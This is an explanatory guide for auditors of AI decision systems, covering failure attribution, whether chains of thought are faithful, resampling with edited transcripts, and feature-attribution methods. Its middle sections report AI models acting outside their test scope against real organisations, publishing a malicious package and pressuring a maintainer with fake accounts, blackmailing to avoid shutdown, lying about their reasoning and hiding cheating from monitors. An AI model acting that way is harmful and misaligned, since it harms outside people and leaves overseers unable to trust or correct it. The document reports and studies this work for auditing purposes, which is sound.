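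As a result, a rule that always names the last step without reading the trace was right in 67 to 96% of failures in three of the researchers' test sets. None of the methods they tried on those sets did better. On failures with a verified decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell nearly to chance. In one of the test sets, a language model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. Most of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition of that step.

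The convention matters less elsewhere. In one set of telephone-support tasks, 87% of failures had a verifiable decisive step, and on Who&When several published methods clearly beat any rule based on a step's position. But an auditor who is offered an attribution tool should ask how much better the tool does than always naming the first or last step. In the report, the auditor should state the definition used and list every step whose correction changed the outcome on a re-run. For the warehouse worker, the auditor would list steps 3 and 6 and state separately whether the officer had a duty to check.

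### Testing a stated reason with a hint

The decisive step often comes with an explanation. At step 6, the agent wrote that it kept €600 because the payslip was the stronger evidence. That may be true, or the agent may have kept €600 because the figure was already in its notes, and only afterwards come up with a reason. Even a careful reader cannot tell which, because the agent would have written the same sentence in either case.

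A reason can also be sensible without being faithful. In and colleagues asked models to explain why they blamed particular steps. Another model scored most of these explanations between 7 and 8 out of 10, based largely on how well they agreed with the experts' reasons. The scores therefore measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reports what led the model to its choice.

In the usual test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then reads the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers, to see whether it mentions the hint.

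The lender's auditor could take 200 applications that the agent recommends approving and add a note to each file: "The branch manager would refuse this one." Suppose the agent now recommends refusing 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40. The auditor would estimate that the reasoning discloses the note's influence 25% of the time. But some recommendations change by chance. If 8 of the 200 change when the auditor repeats the run without the note, the note caused only about 32 of the 40 changes, and the estimate rises to 10 of 32, or 31%.

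Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations argued for the wrong option on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern.

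Later models write much longer chains of thought, and training rewards them for reaching correct answers that way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by adding hints to questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an auditor should not take a long, detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

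Models can deny using information as well as fail to mention it. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden asked models to report any unusual content in the prompt and told them they were allowed to use it. Models still denied relying on hints that the experiment showed they had used. An auditor who asks the lender's agent "did the postcode affect your summary?" therefore learns little from a "no".

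These results depend on the model and the hint, and the models from 2023 and 2025 are now old. A lender therefore cannot use a supplier's average as evidence about its own agent. The auditor should test the version in use, with cues relevant to the complaint, such as an address in a poor area.

### When a model needs its reasoning text

Some researchers think the hint test makes chains of thought look less informative than they are. The usual hints, such as "The answer is C", are so easy to use that they can change a model's output without the model writing down a single step. But in a long calculation, a model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, because it can do only a limited amount of work before each word.

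Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), separating text that justifies an answer from text that is part of computing it. When a task was hard enough to require the second kind, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the text, unless they received substantial help.

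*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports a similar result. METR repeated the hint test with clues that took work to use, such as a calculation whose result gave the answer. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the clue.

Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that models admitted using hints less often on harder questions. This only seems to conflict with the point above, because a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. If anything, copying "C" becomes more attractive when the alternative is solving a difficult chemistry problem. The important factor is whether the suspected influence itself requires written work.

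For the lender, chains of thought are therefore most useful for finding complicated errors and least useful for finding simple prejudice. An agent that adds up irregular income over three bank statements probably needs to write out the sums, so its text is good evidence of which months it counted. But a poor neighbourhood could make the agent's summary slightly harsher without any intermediate step. The applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her is therefore complaining about the kind of influence that the text is most likely to omit.

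The auditor can test whether the written reasoning affected the answer by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and let the model continue to an answer. On some tasks the answer changed often, and on others hardly at all. In the warehouse worker's trace, the auditor could replace "75%" at step 5 with "17%", the correct figure, and see whether the agent still recommends refusal in its summary. If it does, that calculation was probably not the reason for the recommendation, even if the original summary said it was.

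Training can also make the recorded reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An auditor should ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, and whether the log holds the original reasoning or only another model's summary of it.

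### Using stated reasons in an audit

Stated reasons are still useful in an audit because they are quick to read and often point to something the auditor can test. The auditor can draw different conclusions from them depending on their content.

| What the text contains | What the auditor may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden reason: "the area has many defaults" | The agent probably had information about the area and may have used it | Find the source in the log; re-run with a different address |
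| No mention of the postcode | Almost nothing about whether it had an effect | Re-run with a different address anyway |
| A factual claim: "debt payments take 75% of income" | The claim is true or false whatever caused the decision | Compare it with the documents |
| A plan that differs from the next action | Something went wrong at this step, or the text did not guide the action | Examine the step as a possible decisive error |
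| A specific reason: "refused because of short employment history" | A hypothesis about what the output depends on | Lengthen the employment history and re-run |

An admission deserves more weight than a denial or no mention at all, because a model has less incentive to invent a reason that breaks its instructions. It still isn't proof, since a model can mention a neighbourhood that it only guessed at or that didn't affect the result. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also falsified entries because they expected a scorer to read them, so a model's text may be less candid when it is written for an auditor.

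Someone should test a stated reason before the lender uses it in a refusal letter to explain the decision. The reason in the warehouse worker's summary was faithful in the sense that the low income figure did lower his score, but it was also false because he never had that income. A letter repeating it would have correctly explained the refusal and given him the evidence he needed to show the mistake.

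## Re-running a decision with changed evidence

When the lender's agent calculated how much the refused applicant's income varied, it could see her address and had some choice over which months to count. The log can't show whether the address affected that choice, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence either way. The auditor can test this by returning the agent to that moment, changing the address and seeing what it does. Because chance also affects what the agent does, the auditor has to repeat the test many times, which researchers call resampling.

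### The procedure

A resampling test has four steps:

1. Cut the trace at a decision point and keep everything before it as logged.
2. Change one thing in what the model will read.
3. Run the same version of the model from there many times, with the same settings, and count how often it takes the action in question.
4. Do the same from the unedited trace, as a control, and compare the two rates.

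The difference measures dependence:

effect = P(action | edited trace) − P(action | unedited trace)

It takes care to change only one piece of evidence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one of ten retrieved documents at one step and replays the run from there. But a deletion also moves the later documents up the list, which might itself affect the result. The lender's auditor should therefore replace the applicant's address rather than delete it, using one of the same format from a richer area. The new address has to appear on both payslips, or the agent may react to the mismatch.

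A control re-run, with nothing changed, is necessary because the log holds only one outcome and restoring a run can alter what happens next. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for testing diagnoses of agent failures, first re-executes the logged actions and checks that every result matches the log byte for byte. It then replaces one action and compares the outcomes with those of a "paired placebo", a run that is restored and continued in the same way but keeps the agent's original action.

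The auditor also has to choose the point from which to re-run the decision. If the agent has already noted "area with many defaults", changing the address after that point leaves the note in place. Re-running from before the agent first opens a payslip would capture the address's effect through the note, but it gives the runs more time to diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that use websites, in which the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from its list of options. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and edited runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words.

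Once the runs diverge, the log no longer contains the replies the agent needs. The auditor must then supply a working copy of the lender's systems or have another program imitate them. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a simpler method for conversations, changing one of the model's earlier replies and then replaying the user's logged messages, though the user might not have written those messages after a different reply.

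### Why a single re-run says little

The scoring network always returns the same score for the same figures, so one re-run per address is enough. The agent's decisions can vary between runs on the same evidence, so the auditor runs it 200 times with each address. Suppose the applicant's employer paid her late one month, and counting that month makes her income look more irregular. The agent counts the late month in 90 runs with her own address (45%) and in 86 with the other one (43%).

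If the auditor had run the agent only once with each address, the two results would have differed about half the time, since 0.45 × 0.57 + 0.55 × 0.43 = 0.49. The auditor could easily have concluded from a difference that the address determined the decision. Two matching results would have been equally weak evidence that the address had no effect.

Even with 200 runs in each group, the difference of two percentage points is uncertain. Its 95% interval is:

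2 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.43 × 0.57/200) ≈ 2 ± 10 points

Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of experiments. The results are compatible with anything from her address raising the rate by 12 points to lowering it by 8. The auditor can report that a larger effect is unlikely, but not that her address has no effect. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs, and narrowing it to 3 points either way takes about 2,100 in each group. An auditor who tries twenty edits that have no effect should expect about one of them to look as if it does.

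### Anthropic's changed diagnosis

In 2026, experiments of this kind helped overturn a published diagnosis. The AI company Anthropic reported in July that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Each model had to find a hidden flag in a fictional company's network and was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected.

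The models' chains of thought often described the internet as a simulation. From this, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) inferred that the models had believed it, at least at first. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (The harness is the software that runs the test.)

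Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that inference. The company regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models' reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task. The assessment added a fourth incident, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The main experiments covered the original three incidents.

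### Changing the evidence given to Mythos 5

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. The model had read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a nonexistent Python package, and it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. To open an account there, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After about 1,400 actions it published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

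Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that its surroundings were real. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a separate instance of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be probably real. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated only 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

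The comparison is not entirely fair. The separate instances had to answer a question that the original run could ignore, and the original run began with a statement that there was no internet access, which was a reason to doubt the results. But excluding the results that the original run did not address would raise the 1% only to about 1.5%, and the opening statement became less credible as realistic results accumulated.

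The researchers also interrupted the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online.

These tests concerned what the model wrote. To find out what its actions depended on, Anthropic stopped the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload. The researchers added details, such as certificate information, to the tool results to suggest either a real or a simulated system, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, the details suggesting a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside its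 test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever details it saw. At action 58, it did so in about 74% to 89% of runs, and the rates again did not differ significantly between the sets of details.

Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation did not make attacks rarer, although it should have if that belief was what allowed the attack. One much blunter edit did change the model's behavior. When a tool result began with a line stating that the machine was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

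The attack therefore did depend on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was explicit. It is hard to tell why the line worked. Real servers do not normally carry a statement that they are not replicas, so the model may have taken the line as a warning from whoever was running the test.

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued largely because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns followed it.

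| Model turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The message was the same each time, so the drop must come from its position or from the turns that followed it. In those turns the model continued with the attack, so the reminder was further back and the model had an example of ignoring it. The lender's instruction "do not use the applicant's address" also comes at the start of a long run. An auditor checking whether it works should test it followed by as many steps as in a real run.

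### The model that stopped

An unreleased research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three. Late in its run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". In September, the researchers re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions at a time. It ended the attack in only 5.5% of runs, so the outcome that had encouraged Anthropic was lucky.

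How lucky depends on whether each decision to continue is independent of the last. If it is, a 5.5% chance in every ten actions gives a chance of stopping within 100 actions of:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the decisions are closely correlated, a model that continues now may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers tested what the 5.5% depended on. It fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. They also used prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The rate was 0% when the opening stated that the internet was simulated, 100% when it stated that the situation was real, and 14% when it was neutral. The neutral result suggests that prefilling alone may have some effect, so the 100% should be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%.

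In another experiment, the model behaved differently after Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When resampled from the point where its original target went offline, it gave up within four turns every time. When resampled from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

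### Realism and authorisation

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the website and its users were real, so a false belief that it was in a simulation could not explain the attack. Anthropic tested two kinds of evidence: signs that the company was real, and signs that the model had no permission to enter.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, bypass a login or scan | Total |
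|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record of a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The domain record made little difference, while the banner cut the total by about two thirds, so the model's actions evidently depended much more on signs of permission than on realism. The table is weaker evidence that realism had no effect at all. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs in each row, and with that few runs, the drop from 69% to 67% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

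The banner both denied permission and gave a direct command, and either might have mattered. An auditor could separate the two by adding a statement that the company had never heard of the exercise, without telling the model to do anything.

### Limits of edited transcripts

Anthropic warns that its edits and simulated tool results cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the replies of real systems, and an unrealistic reply could have changed what happened next. The cut transcripts also still contained all the model's earlier misconduct, so in some of the re-runs' misconduct the model may have been continuing a pattern. To find out how often the model would begin such an attack, the researchers would have to run the whole task from the start.

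Language models also graded most of the output, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. That holds only if the edit doesn't change how strictly the grader scores. If realistic evidence leads the model being tested to write "this may be a real company", the grader might score the same action more harshly.

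The wording of follow-up questions changes the answers. Mythos 5 often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described the question as private, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

Despite this, Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems a poor reason, given that reading the chain of thought produced the July diagnosis. It is better to use both, reading the text to choose what to edit and re-running the decision to test the edit's effect.

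### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

A separate incident involving Mythos 5 occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

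In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI re-ran the decision with an edited summary. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work to stay within the amount of text they can process. The researchers cut the run off just before the model submitted the change. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

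With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same test on other companies' models, and six of the seven often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly showed a gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident in its results. A model that recognises that its surroundings are fake may behave differently in real ones, so an auditor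 should check the model's reasoning in the re-runs for signs that it has noticed.

A single explicit line stopped the PyPI upload in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 additions did not stop the attack in AISI's. The experiments differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent tool result, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work, when the model was about to carry out a plan it had already made.

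### Dependence at one point and general motives

A resampling test measures the effect of one edit at one point in one transcript, and the same model can behave very differently elsewhere. Anthropic placed a newer model, Claude Opus 5, at key decisions in the three incidents and sampled its next turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript and almost never in the research model's transcript. Testing only one of these transcripts would have given a misleading picture of how cautious Opus 5 is.

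Mythos 5's indifference to realistic details could come from a strong drive to finish its task, a tendency to continue whatever its earlier turns were doing, or training in simulated environments, which may have taught it to assume that uncertain surroundings are fake. Each explanation predicts that mild evidence of realism will change little, so the rates can't show which is right. Järviniemi and colleagues think a drive to complete tasks is the most likely explanation but say this is difficult to analyse, partly because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

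An auditor can narrow down the possible causes of a decision by editing the suspected cause in many different transcripts. Offering the research model a way to end its task tested one suspected cause, pressure to finish, at two points. Finding the same effect across many tasks and models would be better evidence that this pressure matters generally.

If the auditor finds that the address did not affect which months the lender's agent counted, that finding applies only to this applicant and this step. The agent might still write a harsher summary because of her address, or count another applicant's months differently. The auditor would have to test those separately.

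### Resampling single sentences of reasoning

The same method can show which sentences of a chain of thought affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each sentence of its reasoning, they ran the model 100 times from just before the sentence, letting it write a new one, and 100 times from just after the original. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original, because a paraphrase would not test whether the idea mattered.

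Their measure of importance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart:

importance = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each answer when a different sentence replaces the original, q is its probability with the original, and Σ means the sum over all answers. Suppose the lender's agent recommends refusal 80% of the time after writing "her income is irregular" and 50% of the time after writing something else. The importance of that sentence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

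Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable.

An idea can also return later in the reasoning after the auditor removes it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out. The paper used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models tested, such sentences were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed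 how often the models chose blackmail. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.002 is roughly the difference between 50% and 53%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more.

The finding counts against self-preservation as the cause, but Macar and colleagues do not consider it definitive, because a motive could operate inside the model without appearing in its text.

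They also found that the source of an edit matters. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, as did sentences taken from other models. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Models often ignored or soon overrode text that did not fit. If the auditor changes "75%" to "17%" in the warehouse worker's trace and the agent still recommends refusal, the agent may have noticed the odd figure and recalculated. Handwritten text can change a decision, as the research model's prefilled openings showed, but when it does not, that is only weak evidence that the edited content was unimportant to the decision.

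The number of runs required limits how widely an auditor can use the method. The mathematics traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence with 100 continuations would take about 14,400 runs for a single trace. An auditor would normally test only the sentences around a suspected decision point.

Even then, there may be no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but never mentioned it, and moved more and more of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no one sentence responsible. In a separate test, a model judged identical CVs under names suggesting different ethnicities and sexes. Differences in its remarks, such as whether it called a candidate overqualified, accounted on average for 77.5% of the gap in its judgements between Black women's and white men's names, although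 the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. If the applicant's postcode worked in the same way, each sentence about her might look reasonable, and the auditor would learn more by changing the postcode than by removing any one sentence.

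## Measuring which inputs the output depends on

Changing the applicant's address tests a suspicion the auditor already has. Without a suspicion, the auditor has to find out which inputs affected the result, and by how much. The scoring network is a good place to start because it receives only six figures and each comparison takes a single run. The hard part is choosing what to compare the applicant's figures with, and that choice can change the answer.

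### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one figure and leaves the rest alone:

effect = f(her figures, with one changed) − f(her figures)

Here f is the score. The refused applicant has been in her job for 7 months and scored 55. If the network returns 62 for the same application with 24 months, the longer job is worth seven points and would have got her the loan. The auditor can repeat this for every plausible job length and plot the scores as a curve. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe these individual curves and also their average over N applicants, known as partial dependence:

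average score at v = (1/N) × Σ f(applicant i's figures, with the input set to v)

The average curve can hide large effects. If more time in a job raises half of the applicants' scores by six points and lowers the other half's by six, the average curve is flat. The auditor should therefore also look at a sample of individual curves.

Changing one input at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose instead that the network deducts ten points from anyone who has been in their job for under a year or has missed a payment, but only once if both are true, as they are for this applicant. Lengthening her employment alone leaves her score at 55, as does removing only the missed payment, so each input looks irrelevant. Changing both raises her score to 65. An auditor can easily test all 15 pairs of six inputs, but a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs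 and 161,700 groups of three.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input across many applicants. The auditor shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, for example, and checks how much worse the predictions become:

importance = average error with the column shuffled − average error with the original data

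Suppose the network wrongly predicts whether 150 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid. With incomes shuffled it gets 210 wrong, and with job lengths shuffled it still gets 150 wrong. Income then has an importance of 0.06 and job length has none. But job length may still have changed many scores, if it corrected as many predictions as it spoiled. An auditor who wants to know about dependence should compare the scores themselves:

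average change = (1/N) × Σ (score after shuffling − original score)²

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two measures are equal under squared-error loss if the model predicts perfectly. Real models don't predict perfectly, so the auditor has to choose between the measures.

Both measures have a problem with related inputs, because shuffling creates people who cannot exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that receives sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Shuffling the lender's incomes could produce someone who earns €900 a month and pays €1,500 a month towards debts. The training data contained nobody like that, so the network had no examples from which to learn an answer.

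To measure how much correlated inputs distort the results of shuffling, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula with ten inputs. Five had equal effects, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Shuffling made neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) appear to depend more on the correlated pair than on the other three. The pair often ranked above another input whose true effect was 20% larger. When none of the inputs were correlated, the ranking was right.

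Borgonovo and colleagues avoid most impossible combinations of input values by shuffling only the part of an input that cannot be predicted from the other inputs, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. However, this measures only how much the model relies on that part. If two inputs always match, neither has an unpredictable part to shuffle, so both get an importance of zero even if the model relies entirely on one of them. The unrestricted average change, by contrast, is zero only if the model ignores the input. Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the input. That shows whether a different model could manage without it, but the complaint is about the model the lender installed.

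### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that an auditor fits to the outputs of a complicated one. The auditor might send the scoring network 10,000 applications and find the weighted sum of the six figures that comes closest to its scores. The usual measure of fit is:

R² = 1 − Σ(score − surrogate's score)² / Σ(score − average score)²

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the average.

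A surrogate can fit the scores very well and still miss a rule that matters. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15, and a hidden rule takes ten points from 1% of applicants, regardless of their other figures. The rule contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99 to a total variance of 15² = 225. A surrogate that reproduces everything except this rule has an R² of 0.996, yet 400 of the lender's 40,000 applicants a year lose ten points.

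A surrogate can also approximate the model just for applications similar to one applicant's. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of an application, gets the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs, counting the closest copies most. The result depends on how much the copies vary. If the network adds ten points once someone has been in a job for a year, copies with job lengths of 4 to 10 months show no effect of job length, but copies with 0 to 24 months show a clear one. Both results are correct for the range they cover, so an auditor has to report the range with the result.

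### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the score. The auditor imagines revealing the inputs to the model one after another and credits each with the change it causes. Because the change can depend on what the model already knows, the method averages over every possible order:

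credit for input i = average over all orders of [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)]

Here v is the model's score when given only the inputs in the brackets. Suppose a model gives a score of 10 with neither input, 30 with income alone, 20 with job length alone, and 50 with both.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to job length |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
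| Job length first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The credits add up to 40, the difference between the score when both inputs are known and the score when neither is. This property, called completeness, makes Shapley values attractive for a report because they account for the whole score.

The credits do not show interactions. Income alone adds 20 points and job length alone adds 10, but together they add 40. The method splits the extra 10 points equally, so income is credited with 25 and job length with 15. A model in which the two inputs always added those amounts would get the same credits, even though a longer job would add 15 points for someone with a good income, instead of the 20 it adds here.

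The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Six inputs have 64 combinations, and 30 have about a billion. SHAP, the most popular software for this purpose, therefore usually estimates the credits from a sample of combinations, unless the type of model allows a shortcut.

### What it means for an input to be unknown

A scoring network cannot run with a blank in place of income, so someone has to define v, its output when some inputs are missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several definitions in use and shows that they give very different results. Two are especially important for audits. The marginal version fills in a missing input with values from the whole population, ignoring what is known about the applicant. The conditional version uses only values from people who match the applicant on the known inputs.

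A hypothetical model receives income and postcode, each 0 or 1, and returns a score of 40 × income. In the town where it is used, half the people have 1 for both inputs and the other half have 0 for both. An auditor wants to explain the score of an applicant with income 1.

| Known inputs | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Income only | 40 | 40 |
| Postcode only | 20 | 40 |
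| Both | 40 | 40 |
| **Credit to income** | **20** | **10** |
| **Credit to postcode** | **0** | **10** |

The versions differ only when the postcode alone is known. The marginal version draws income values from everyone, so the average score stays at 20. The conditional version draws them only from people with postcode 1, who all have income 1, so the average score is already 40 and revealing the income doesn't change it.

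The marginal version measures whether the score changes when someone alters the postcode and leaves income alone. The score does not change, so a lender who says the model does not use postcodes is right. The conditional version measures how much knowing the postcode helps to predict the score, which in this case is a great deal. An auditor who took the conditional credit of 10 as proof that the model used the postcode would wrongly accuse the lender, a danger that Sundararajan and Najmi point out for fairness reviews. The same credit could still be a useful warning that scores follow an attribute the lender withheld.

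Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and used each version to rank the factors behind each applicant's predicted risk of default. Setting the top-ranked factors to their average values reduced the predicted risk much more when the marginal version chose them. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a model that adds up weighted inputs:

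marginal credit = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

That equals the change in the output from setting the input to its average. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. This is useful to a biologist who wants to find those genes, but not to an applicant deciding what to change, because changing an input that the model ignores doesn't affect the output.

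Each version has a practical weakness. The marginal version tests the model on people who cannot exist, such as someone with postcode 1 and income 0 in this town. The conditional version requires the auditor to estimate how the inputs vary together, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes is usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi tried the conditional version on a diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs. They took the matching people from the training data, and the seven unused inputs also received credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients matched exactly, and all ten inputs received identical credit.

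The comparison group matters even when everyone agrees on the version. Suppose a model adds one point for every €100 of monthly income. Compared with all applicants, who earn €2,600 on average, the refused applicant's income of €2,150 lowers her score by 4.5 points. Compared with other refused applicants, who earn €1,900 on average, it raises her score by 2.5 points. A lender could choose the group that makes its letter look better, so the auditor should set the group beforehand.

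### Why explanations of one model disagree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to two main causes: how a method divides up interactions and how it treats correlated inputs. To address this, it splits applicants into groups within which these choices make little difference. Random sampling also adds variation. In an experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. An auditor can remove this sampling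 variation by using more samples. The other disagreements remain because the methods answer different questions, so a majority vote among them would not help.

Rankings can also change when the lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (covering every input). If income and debt carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, so it is not stable. A computer has checked the proof, and the researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

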